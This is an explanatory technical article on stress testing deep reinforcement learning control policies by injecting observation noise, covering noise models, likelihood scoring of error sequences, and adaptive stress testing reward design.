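# Likelihood-weighted stress testing of deep reinforcement learning policies through observation noise

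## What is being tested when noise is added to what a policy observes?

Likelihood-weighted stress testing is a way to look for accidents in simulation before they happen in service. A search program adds errors to the readings that a controller receives, keeps the sequences of errors that end in an accident, and ranks them by how likely they are to occur in practice. The controller is a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning (deep RL). A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does, and here it is usually a neural network. Deep RL produces the network by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulator over many thousands of runs, called episodes, and collects a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward. After training, the tester freezes the network, which becomes the system under test and does not change during the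 test.

At each time step, a policy chooses an action based on an observation, which may differ from the true state. In Lunar Lander, a common exercise in the field, the policy controls a small simulated spacecraft. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes the lander with eight variables, including its horizontal and vertical position, velocities and angle. Its policy, trained by proximal policy optimization (PPO, a widely used deep RL algorithm), chooses between four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, main or right engine. The standard simulation gives the policy the exact values of the variables, which no real spacecraft could do. *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore adds a random error to the lander's observed location, because a real craft would have to infer its position from something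 like radar.

A filter often processes the sensor readings before they reach the policy. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) tested a different simulated lander, which takes noisy readings of its rotation rate, horizontal speed and height above the ground. An extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines each new reading with a prediction from the equations of motion, uses these to estimate the lander's full state. The policy acts on this state estimate. The filter smooths an error in one reading and spreads its effect on the policy's input over several steps.

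The tester also has to define the failure event, the outcome that counts as unacceptable. In the PPO experiment, failure meant not landing safely on the pad within a set number of steps. Delecki and colleagues defined it as touching down faster than 6 meters per second. A craft that lands gently beside the pad therefore fails only under the first definition.

Finally, the methods treat the policy as a black box. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) defines a black box as a system whose inner workings are either unknown or too complex to reason about. A neural network can therefore be a black box even when the tester has all its weights. According to the survey, mathematical proofs about small networks are possible, but networks with millions of weights are generally too large for them. The tester instead feeds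 in inputs and observes the outputs, which can reveal failures but cannot, in practice, prove that there are none.

### One time step

Write $s_t$ for the true state at time step $t$, $x_t$ for the disturbance (the error that the tester adds), $o_t$ for the observation, $a_t$ for the action and $\pi$ for the policy. In the simplest case one step of the simulation is

$$o_t = s_t + x_t, \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

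The last expression means that the simulator draws the next state from a distribution that depends on the present state and the action. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) gives a more general version, in which a disturbance may alter the observation, alter the action, or act on the system directly. With observation noise alone, the disturbance directly alters only the observation.

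Suppose the lander is exactly over the center of the pad and the tester shifts its observed position one meter to the right. The policy fires an engine to move left and correct the false offset. The simulator computes the next state from the true position, so the lander's own engine moves it left of center. The next step starts from this worse position, with a new disturbance added to the observation.

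This repeats until the craft lands, crashes or runs out of time. The whole sequence of disturbances is the disturbance trajectory. If the simulator and the policy have no other source of randomness, the starting state and the disturbance trajectory determine everything that happens, so Corso and colleagues write the simulation as a function from disturbance trajectories to state trajectories. A tester who finds a sequence that causes a crash can reproduce the crash by replaying the sequence from the same starting state.

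### Why small errors matter in a closed loop

The action changes the state, and the state determines the next observation. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. A little arithmetic shows what it does to errors. Let $h_t$ be the lander's true horizontal distance from the center of the pad, in meters, and suppose that at each step the policy moves the craft back by a fifth of the distance it observes:

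$$h_{t+1} = h_t - 0.2\,(h_t + x_t).$$

This is a toy example, since a real lander has momentum and a neural network is not linear. If the craft starts over the center, a single observation error of 1 m moves it 0.2 m off, and later steps correct most of that. A test that feeds the policy one input at a time and measures how far the action shifts would record 0.2 m, and the policy might well pass. Ten errors of 1 m in a row, all to the same side, leave the craft 0.89 m off, even though each action is only 0.2 m from the right one. If failure means touching down more than 0.8 m from the center, this landing fails.

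The order of the errors also matters. Ten errors of 1 m that alternate between left and right leave the craft only 0.10 m off. The loop corrects errors as well as accumulating them, so a sequence is dangerous when its errors persist in one direction or come too late to be corrected.

Badly timed observation errors appeared in a simulation of the F-16 fighter's ground collision avoidance system, one of the test cases of Delecki and colleagues in 2024. The aircraft starts at 578 feet with its nose 27 degrees down and its wings rolled 22 degrees, and the controller has to level the wings and then pull up. The experimenters disturbed the observed orientation and angular velocity. In the sequences their method learned to produce, the error in the observed roll angle grew just before the pull-up, which delayed the maneuver and caused more crashes. Timing also mattered in the most likely crash of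 the lander that Delecki and colleagues tested in 2023. Its height reading was slightly too low at first, then too high when the craft needed more thrust.

Neither of those controllers came from deep RL, and there are further reasons to expect trouble with a policy that did. When the policy chooses among four discrete actions, a small error in the observed position usually doesn't change the action, but near the boundary between two actions it changes which engine fires. Drift can also carry the craft into states it seldom visited in training, where there is little reason to trust the network.

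A tester therefore has to search the very large space of whole sequences. In the F-16 case, one episode has six error components at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 numbers.

### The cost of waiting for a failure

The simplest approach, Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw disturbances at random from a noise model (a probability distribution over disturbance trajectories), run the simulator many times, and count the failures. It needs no knowledge of the policy, and its estimate of the failure rate is right on average. But it works poorly when failures are rare. If a policy fails in one episode in a million, a million episodes will contain one failure on average, and there is about a 37 percent chance that they contain none.

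A clean record does carry some information. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that remains compatible with such a record at 95 percent confidence solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$ and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, a tester needs about three million episodes, all of them clean. Medical reviewers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial suffered, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them that zero events do not show a treatment to be harmless.

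The amount of failure-free testing needed depends on the failure rate one wants to rule out. *CORE-RL* (2026), a work on the reliability of black-box RL policies, gives the general zero-failure bound as $1-\delta^{1/N}$ for $N$ episodes at confidence $1-\delta$. In its example of a simulated walking robot, about 45 episodes without failure suffice to certify a failure rate of 5 percent at 90 percent confidence. Road vehicles need far more testing. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to demonstrate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at 95 percent confidence, which matches the rate given by dividing three by 275 million.

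Testing in simulation is easier than testing on the road, but deep RL policies can fail so rarely that random sampling is impractical even in simulation. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained policies to keep a simulated humanoid standing. Their median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester sampling at random would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than were used in training, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, and the expected wait for the first one was 77 hours. They also compared 50 versions of a humanoid policy saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The randomness came mainly from the starting pose, not from observation errors, but the number of episodes needed depends only on how rare failures are.

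Estimating a failure rate takes more episodes than finding one failure. For $n$ episodes and a failure probability of $p$, the typical relative error of a Monte Carlo estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$. An estimate accurate to 10 percent therefore takes around a hundred failures, or a hundred million episodes if the failure rate is one in a million. For the F-16 case, Delecki and colleagues used ten million random simulations to establish a reference failure rate of about 6.6 in 100,000. With only 50,000 simulations, enough for three or four failures, Monte Carlo estimates differed from the reference by 74 percent on average. At rates near one in a billion, they note, the method may need billions of samples. The resulting failure rate and handful of crashes give an engineer little guidance on what to repair.

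### Three marks of the subject

Random sampling wastes nearly all its effort on safe episodes. A directed search spends it near the failures, and it then has to decide which failures are worth having. Corso and colleagues separate three tasks here. Falsification looks for any disturbance trajectory that causes a failure. Failure probability estimation asks how often failures occur. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing trajectory to which the noise model gives the highest density:

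$$\max_x \; p(x) \quad \text{subject to } x \text{ causing a failure.}$$

That last task is the core of likelihood-weighted testing. The best-known method is adaptive stress testing, which *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) presents as falsification that also maximizes probability.

In the toy lander, a single error on the last step would have to measure about 4.5 m to push the craft as far off as ten errors of 1 m did. If the noise model draws each error independently from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 m, the run of ten small errors has about 140 times the density of the one large error, so it is the failure to look at first. The alternating sequence has exactly the same density as the run, but the craft lands safely. Density can therefore rank the failures that a search has found, but it cannot identify failures by itself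 or measure how often the policy fails.

Three features together define the subject: the system under test is a policy trained by deep RL, the disturbances enter through its observations, and the search ranks failures by likelihood. Each feature excludes much related work. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* lists sensor noise as one kind of disturbance, along with the weather and the behavior of other agents, and many tests vary only the latter two. The attacks that *Gimitest* (2026) describes alter what an RL policy observes, but they look for the most damaging change within a fixed size limit and treat every change within that limit as equally allowed. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) instead studies how far the observation model can depart from the one the designers assumed before a policy's performance drops below a set level.

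Fewer studies than one might expect combine likelihood scoring, observation noise and a deep RL policy. The 2023 paper by Delecki and colleagues scores failures by likelihood in all three of its experiments, but none of them has the other two features together. The pendulum experiment tests a policy trained by PPO, but the disturbance is a physical torque. The lander experiment adds noise to observations, but the policy is a neural network trained to copy a table of actions computed beforehand. In the third experiment, a car approaching a crosswalk receives noisy measurements of a pedestrian's position and speed, but the search also controls the pedestrian's movement, and the car follows a hand-written driving model. The method is also not black-box, since it needs gradients through the simulator and the controller. Results of this kind are good evidence about how the search behaves but much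 weaker evidence about how deep RL policies fail.

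## Which observation errors are plausible, and how is their likelihood scored?

A search that ranks failures by likelihood depends on a noise model that the tester has to supply. Corso and colleagues say this model can come from expert knowledge or data. In driving research, it is often a perception error model, a statistical substitute for the sensors and the software that interprets them. *PEM* (2023) defines the perceived world as the true world plus an error, where "world" means a list of nearby objects with their positions, speeds and other properties. The simulator already holds the true list, so it only has to add randomly drawn errors, without rendering camera images.

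*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) focuses on three classes of error: random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. If a noise model is built for one class, the likelihood it assigns to errors of another can be wrong by a very large factor.

### Adding up the cost of a sequence

The simplest noise model draws a fresh error at every step from the same bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, regardless of what came before. The density of a whole disturbance trajectory is then the product of the densities of its steps, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

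$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{x_t^2}{2\sigma^2} \;-\; T\log\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}\right).$$

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, recommend scoring each step by its log-probability because the scores then add up to the log-likelihood of the whole trajectory. The sum also works for more complex noise models. If the noise depends on the state, each term becomes $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, and if it depends on earlier errors, each term is conditional on those errors.

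For sequences of the same length and a fixed $\sigma$, the last part of the formula is constant and doesn't affect comparisons. The remaining part, with its sign reversed, is the penalty for the errors, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Over ten steps with a standard deviation of 1, a constant error of 1 has a penalty of $10 \times 1/2 = 5$ nats. A single error of 4, with no error at the other steps, has a penalty of $16/2 = 8$ nats. The probability density of the constant error is therefore $e^3$, or about 20, times that of the single error.

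But this order depends on the size of the spike. A single error of 3 lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats, so it is slightly more likely than the steady bias. Under independent noise, a mild bias that lasts the whole episode is therefore about as plausible as one bad reading, which is wrong for many real sensors.

### Errors that persist

Satellite positioning is the best-documented case. *An Open-Source Gazebo Plugin for GNSS Multipath Signal Emulation* (2022) cites earlier studies in which correlated noise models fitted receiver errors better than uncorrelated ones. The standard correlated model is the first-order Gauss–Markov process, in which each error is a fraction $\rho$ of the previous one plus a fresh random part:

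$$x_{t+1} = \rho\,x_t + \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon_t, \qquad \rho = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}.$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is a standard Gaussian draw, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\tau$ is the correlation time, over which an error's influence fades. The square root keeps the overall spread at $\sigma$ for any $\rho$. *Towards Hybrid Lunar PNT* (2025) uses this process for satellite orbit and clock errors, and reports that Gallon and colleagues determined its time constant and variance for GPS and Galileo from recorded data.

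With $\sigma = 1$ the cost of a sequence becomes

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[x_1^2 + \sum_{t=2}^{T}\frac{(x_t-\rho\,x_{t-1})^2}{1-\rho^2}\right].$$

Raising the step-to-step correlation $\rho$ to 0.9 changes the scores of the same two sequences, although the errors and the policy stay the same. The constant error of 1 adds 0.5 nats at the first step. At each later step the model predicts 0.9, so the error differs from the prediction by only 0.1 and adds 0.026 nats. The total is about 0.7 nats. The spike of 4 in the middle of the episode adds 42 nats when it appears and another 34 when it vanishes, because the model predicts 3.6 for the following step and the error is zero. Its total is about 76 nats, or 42 if it falls on the first or last step, where it makes only one jump. The smaller spike of 3, which ranked ahead of the constant error under independent noise, now scores 43 nats and ranks far behind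 it.

A correlation of 0.9 is not extreme. For a controller that acts ten times a second, it corresponds to a correlation time of about one second, and *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) considers receiver errors with correlation times of up to 30 seconds. That paper studies a test for counterfeit satellite signals, not a controller, but it shows how much damage a wrong noise model can do. A threshold set for uncorrelated noise rejected 88 to 100 percent of genuine signals once the correlation time reached two seconds. A version of the test that allowed for correlation rejected less than 0.4 percent when it used the right correlation time. For correlation times of ten seconds or more, assuming twice the true value raised false rejections to between 27 and 61 percent.

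Some errors persist for a whole episode, such as the constant bias of a sensor mounted at a slight angle. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) models this with two parts, one drawn once per sensor for the whole simulation run and the other drawn afresh at each measurement. If the fixed part accounts for 90 percent of the variance, the constant error of 1 in the ten-step example lowers the log-likelihood by 0.55 nats and the spike of 4 lowers it by 72, similar to the results under the Gauss–Markov model. *Cramér-Rao Bounds for Polynomial Signal Estimation using Sensors with AR(1) Drift* (2012) also splits the observation error in two, but lets the persistent part drift slowly.

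Engineers can separate white noise from slow drift in recorded data. *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022) describes the Allan deviation, the usual tool for gyroscopes. It is calculated by averaging the record over windows of a given length and measuring how much neighboring averages differ. White noise, which is uncorrelated from one moment to the next, averages out as the windows lengthen, so the deviation falls until slow drift makes it rise again. The recording conditions also matter. *Quantifying the Sim2real Gap for GPS and IMU Sensors* (2024) based its simulated GPS noise on measurements from a stationary vehicle, which contain none of the errors that motion causes. It also notes that AirSim, a widely used simulator, adds no noise to the GPS position.

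Testers of motion planners have begun to test the two kinds of noise separately. *Shift & Drift* (2026) adds white noise to a planner's commands in one test. In another, it uses noise with a correlation time of half a second, so the planner has to correct an accumulating error. These disturbances are standardized proxies that aren't meant to reproduce particular hardware, which limits how well their likelihoods could reflect how often such errors occur on a real system.

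### Mahalanobis distance as a substitute

Many searches replace the log-density with the Mahalanobis distance, the size of an error in units of its spread. For a single number it is $M = |x - \mu|/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean error. For several numbers at once it is

$$M = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which holds the spreads of the components and the correlations between them. For Gaussian noise the cost in nats is exactly $M^2/2$. The square is essential when the search adds up steps, and published scores have left it out.

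Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a hand-written driving model approaching a crosswalk. The search controlled both the pedestrian's movement and the noise in the car's measurements of the pedestrian. Each step before a collision cost $\log(1+M)$. The 2020 formulation describes the crosswalk score as the plain distance $M$. Applied to the ten-step sequences, the candidate scores give the following costs:

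| Errors over ten steps | Independent noise | Correlation 0.9 | Sum of $M$ | Sum of $\log(1+M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error of 1 | 5 | 0.7 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Single error of 4, mid-episode | 8 | 76 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Single error of 3, mid-episode | 4.5 | 43 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Errors of 1, alternating in sign | 5 | 86 | 10 | 6.9 |

The last two columns use the distance of each step separately, with a standard deviation of 1. In the first two rows, both rank the single large error ahead of the steady bias, although the bias has 20 times the Gaussian density. A search that uses these measures will favor a few large errors over many small ones. The bottom row matters for a closed-loop controller, since alternating errors mostly cancel but have exactly the same density as a steady bias if the noise is independent. If the noise persists, alternating errors are almost impossible.

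The crosswalk experiment shows a related effect. One of the two search algorithms that Koren and colleagues compared could not reduce the sensor noise to zero, and small errors remained throughout the episode. In the first scenario, its solution scored −131, and −71 when they recomputed the score without the noise. They attribute the gap to noise adding up over a long episode. The form of the score probably contributed, because $\log(1+M)$ penalizes an isolated error of a tenth of a standard deviation by 0.095, while the penalty under the Gaussian density would be 0.005 nats.

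### Spread that grows with distance

Cameras, radar and lidar locate distant objects less accurately than near ones, so a single $\sigma$ is too small at long range or too large at short range. *CoPEM* (2022) divides the surroundings into zones, with lower detection rates and larger errors in the farther ones. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data* (2026) simulates highway driving with low and high levels of distance-dependent noise. For objects that other vehicles report, it adds a Gaussian satellite-positioning error with a standard deviation of 2 m.

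Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, let the spread grow in a straight line. They tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck, which follows a hierarchy of rules and is not a deep RL policy, and they disturbed the perceived position of the nearest vehicle. With $x$ as the distance to that vehicle along the road and $y$ as the distance across it, both in meters, the standard deviations are

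$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1, \qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2.$$

For a car 50 m ahead and 4 m to the side, this gives standard deviations of 2 m lengthwise and 0.225 m sideways. An error of 1 m along the road then lowers the log-likelihood by 0.125 nats, while the same error across the road lowers it by 9.9 nats. The search could move the perceived car almost 9 m along the road for the same reduction as that 1 m sideways error. These two lines of the specification therefore strongly influence what kind of crash the search reports as likely.

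When the spread varies with the state, the $\log\sigma$ term no longer drops out as a constant. An error-free step with the other vehicle 100 m ahead then scores 0.9 nats lower than one with it 10 m ahead. The constant also fails to cancel between episodes of different lengths. Warner and colleagues sum the log-densities up to the collision, and they note that their totals for random simulations without a crash are not directly comparable because they cover the whole episode. Failures that end at different times are hard to compare for the same reason. Measuring the position error in centimeters instead of meters lowers the total by 9.2 nats per step, which would move a longer failure down the ranking even though the failure itself is unchanged. Half the squared Mahalanobis distance avoids this, because an error-free step adds zero to it at any range and in any unit.

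### Missed detections

A detector can also miss an object altogether, which a bell curve around the true position can't describe. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) lists missed detection, misclassification and occlusion (one object hiding another) among the common faults of learned perception systems. A simple model gives each frame a probability of a miss. The sum over steps then adds the logarithms of actual probabilities, which have no units.

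Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, built such a model from data. They ran a camera-based obstacle detector on KITTI, a dataset of real traffic images, and recorded which of 37,498 labeled obstacles it found. They then trained a small neural network to predict the chance of detection from each obstacle's type, position, orientation and how much of it was hidden. In simulation, this network replaced the detector as the input to a hand-written braking controller.

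To show how rare a crash can be, they consider a detector that is right 99 percent of the time and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle for a full second, or 20 frames. The probability is $0.01^{20}$, or one in $10^{40}$. This assumes that misses are independent. If the detector is still right 99 percent of the time overall, but each miss has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, the probability of missing 20 given frames is $0.01 \times 0.9^{19}$, about one in 740.

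Innes and Ramamoorthy's fitted model lies between these cases. A partly hidden car stays partly hidden for many frames, so the network predicts a low chance of detecting it throughout. But the model treats the effects of causes missing from its inputs, such as time of day, weather and reflections from the road, as independent in every frame. It also cannot produce false detections. Their estimate of the crash probability, around 5 in $10^{15}$, depends on all of these modelling choices.

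Field evidence favors modeling observation errors as persistent. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports two drives, at 10 and 25 miles an hour, toward a stop sign that a person partly blocked. Detection came late, and in the slower drive the system recognized the sign confidently at first and then failed to. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compared random misses with those from a lidar model in which trucks and buses hide the vehicles behind them. The average number of visible vehicles was similar in both, but the realistic misses formed lasting gaps and caused a traffic-signal controller to underestimate delays. The random misses did less harm because they were brief and unbiased. A noise model can therefore match a sensor's miss rate and still understate the danger.

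Studies that corrupt the observations of deep RL policies use a wider range of faults but do not assign them likelihoods. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, trained agents on driving and navigation tasks and then injected Gaussian noise, occlusion, glare, jitter, color distortion and delay into their sensors. They measured how much reward the agents lost, which does not require knowing how often each fault occurs. A tester would need each fault's rate as well as its effect to rank such failures. A fault that begins in one episode out of 10,000 lowers an episode's log-likelihood by 9.2 nats once, and may then corrupt every later frame while lowering it little further.

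### Errors left by a state estimator

Many policies never receive raw readings, so the tester has to decide whether to disturb the readings or the state estimate. In the crosswalk experiment, Koren and colleagues add the noise before an alpha-beta tracker, a simple filter that they set to move its estimate 85 percent of the way toward each new reading. An isolated error of 1 m shifts the estimated position by 0.85 m at once, and about 0.13 m of that shift remains one step later, so the filter changes the noise only slightly.

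A slower filter changes the noise a great deal. If the estimate moves only 10 percent of the way toward each new reading, a single error fades by a tenth per step. Independent errors in the readings then become errors in the estimate with a step-to-step correlation of 0.9 and about 23 percent of the original spread. (Both calculations leave out the filter's estimate of speed.) A tester who bypasses the filter and adds independent noise directly to the state estimate is therefore scoring sequences that the filter would hardly ever produce.

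Estimates from a camera and motion sensors can also drift without limit. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes a racing drone with one camera and a cheap motion sensor, whose estimated position drifted most on long, fast flights with aggressive maneuvers. The team corrected the drift by detecting the race gates. *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Vision-based Autonomous Drone Racing* (2022) simulated position drift for a learned racing policy that relies on state estimates, and its success rate collapsed quickly as the drift grew.

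Drift of this kind makes likelihood harder to define because the errors depend on how the policy flies. In their 2024 formulation, Delecki and colleagues let the probability density of a disturbance depend on the current state. They mention that it could also depend on observations and actions, but leave that case out for simplicity.

### Measured noise and required noise

Fitting a noise model to recorded errors is laborious, and the result seldom looks like independent Gaussian noise. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll et al., 2024) fitted error models to three camera-based detectors on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded drives, and measured how far each model's error curves differed from the real detector's. For one detector's position errors, the difference was 0.479 for a fixed Gaussian, 0.120 for a model that used each object's state and visibility, and 0.053 for the paper's own generative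 network, which uses the whole scene. Most of the improvement came from letting the noise depend on the object. The generative network can also produce false detections and errors that affect groups of objects together.

They then searched for harmful errors within a plausible range, set at one, two or three standard deviations of the network's internal variables. For one detector, searching within three standard deviations raised the planned collisions of an imitation-trained planner from 3.4 to 6.2 percent of scenes. The errors that caused collisions were no larger overall than the detector's real ones. This is good evidence that ordinary-looking errors can be dangerous, but the model treats one scene at a time and gives no density for a sequence of errors.

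*Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025) compared distances measured in aerial video with the true distances for a small sample of 60 stretches of travel. The lengthwise error averaged 0.28 m, with a standard deviation of 1.08 m, and its correlation with the sideways error was −0.29. These errors came from a video tracker, not a vehicle's own sensor, so the numbers do not transfer to a truck. But they show a bias and a correlation between directions, both of which the trucking specification sets to zero.

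Warner and colleagues know that real sensor noise is complex and skewed, but they chose not to measure it. They treat their formula as an upper bound that a sensor must meet, which ties the results to a safety specification instead of one particular sensor. They argue that a sensor that meets this requirement injects disturbances no larger than the model's, so safety should be at least as good as the simulations suggest.

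The argument holds in the simplest case, such as the toy lander from the previous section, again with ten steps and failure at more than 0.8 m from the center. With independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 m, it fails in 1.6 percent of landings. Halving the standard deviation while keeping the errors independent reduces this to about 1.4 in a million. The ranking of failures by likelihood also stays the same, because the squared-error term in the log-likelihood is multiplied by four for every failure.

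The argument fails when errors are correlated from one step to the next. If the better sensor's errors, which have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, have a step-to-step correlation of 0.9, their average over ten steps has a standard deviation of 0.43 m. The figure for the noisier sensor with independent errors is only 0.32 m, because persistent errors average out less. With the correlated errors, the lander fails in 4.0 percent of landings, two and a half times as often as under the noise that was meant to be the worst case. A limit on the spread of errors at each step is therefore not enough for a closed loop. Satellite navigation has faced the same problem, and *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (2020) is part of a line of work that seeks bounds for correlated errors, including bounds on the strength of the noise at every frequency.

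*Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) also gives that field's exact definition of a Gaussian bound on an error. A zero-mean Gaussian bounds the error if, on each side of zero, it gives at least as much probability as the real error distribution to errors beyond any given size. The Gaussian has half its probability on each side of zero, so a continuous error distribution must too, which makes its median zero. A sensor with a lasting bias to one side therefore has no such bound, however wide the Gaussian, and a requirement in this form would have to limit the bias separately.

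The argument also depends on harm rising steadily with the size of the error, but safety checks can break that pattern. Suppose a filter discards any reading more than 0.3 m off, and an error between 0.2 and 0.3 m to the left causes a crash. If the sensor's standard deviation is 1 m, 3.9 percent of readings fall in that range. For a better sensor with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, 9.4 percent do, because fewer of its errors are large enough for the filter to discard. A neural network that switches between actions could have similar dangerous ranges, and a black-box test can't rule them out.

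A position requirement also leaves out missed detections, which need a separate limit on how often they occur and how long they last. Someone also has to check that the sensor complies. The drone planner in *SANDO* (2026) assumes that its estimates of obstacles are never off by more than 0.3 m. On the real drone, the error was about 0.30 m, and 0.43 m for a walking person. The drone completed all twelve experiments without a collision, but its safety theorem no longer covered them.

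## How does adaptive stress testing find a likely failure?

A noise model can score a disturbance trajectory only after someone has found one. Adaptive stress testing (AST) automates the finding. A reinforcement learning algorithm chooses the errors, and its reward depends on how likely they are and whether the episode ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the task of most-likely failure analysis, step by step, as

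$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_T \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states. Under zero-mean noise the product is largest when every error is zero, and a competent policy doesn't fail then. The search therefore looks for the cheapest departure from zero that still causes a failure.

The formula assumes that each disturbance depends only on the current state. Drifting sensor errors, which depend on earlier errors, fit this assumption only if the tester includes the latest error in the state.

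In their 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues give two reasons for finding the most likely failure. It shows one way the system can fail, and its likelihood is an upper bound on the likelihood of every other failure. The bound holds only if the search has found the global maximum, and they warn that AST can converge to a local one. The bound also applies only to individual sequences, so many slightly less likely sequences could together be far more probable than the most likely one.

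### Turning the search into a decision problem

AST models the choice of errors as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. In an MDP, the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action.

The terminology can be confusing because the simulation now contains two agents. Only the solver learns, and it chooses the disturbances, which AST papers call "actions". The policy under test is part of the solver's environment, along with the physics.

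Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, list four functions that the simulator must offer:

- Initialize loads a starting state.
- Step applies one disturbance and advances the simulation by one time step.
- IsTerminal returns true if the episode is over.
- IsFailure returns true if the failure event has occurred.

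For the lander, one call to Step would run the loop once, from the disturbed observation to the new true position. The solver also needs each disturbance's density, which Step returns in Lee and colleagues' version. None of this requires the policy's weights or gradients.

The reward then encodes the constrained problem. Warner and colleagues use this form:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the episode ends in failure,}\\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends safely,}\\ \log p(x_t) & \text{at every other step.}\end{cases}$$

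Here $d_{\min}$ is the truck's shortest distance to another vehicle during the episode, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are constants that the tester sets. The rewards in a failing episode sum to the log-likelihood of its disturbance trajectory, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely. Lee and colleagues allow a bonus at failure instead of zero, but a bonus of 1,000 with no fixed penalty ranks episodes exactly as a penalty of 1,000 with no bonus does. Neither version accounts for the severity of the failure, so a scrape and a high-speed crash earn the same final reward.

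### How large the penalty must be

The reward leads to failures only if the penalty outweighs the likelihood that a failure costs. Suppose the likeliest failure has a total log-likelihood of −800. A safe episode with small errors has a log-likelihood of −60 and a closest distance of 2, and $c$ is 100. The safe episode's total is

$$-60 - \alpha - 100 \times 2 = -260 - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1000$ the safe episode scores −1,260, which is lower than the failure's −800. With $\alpha = 500$ it scores −760, which is higher, so a solver that maximizes its reward will learn not to cause the failure. The two totals are equal at $\alpha = 540$. If $\alpha$ is too low, the tester would see a completed search that found no failure, and might attribute that result to the policy's robustness.

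More generally, the failure scores higher when $\alpha + c\,d_{\min}$ exceeds the gap between the two log-likelihoods. The tester can't calculate that gap in advance, because the search hasn't yet found the most likely failure, but can use any known failure to choose $\alpha$. If the noise has a fixed spread and the episodes have equal length, it is enough for $\alpha$ to exceed the log-likelihood gap between an error-free episode and the known failure, since the gap for the most likely failure is no larger.

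Lee and colleagues derive their reward from the constrained problem by replacing the sum of log-likelihoods with the product of likelihoods while leaving the final reward unchanged. This preserves the order among failures but not their order relative to safe episodes. The method works because they also require the difference between the bonus and the penalty to be "sufficiently large".

Discounting can make a penalty too small even if it looks large enough. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty after 100 steps shrinks to 37 percent of its size. If both episodes in the example last 100 steps and spread their log-likelihood evenly, the safe episode now scores higher even at $\alpha = 1000$, with −477 against −507 for the failure. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 so that every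 step's likelihood counts in full.

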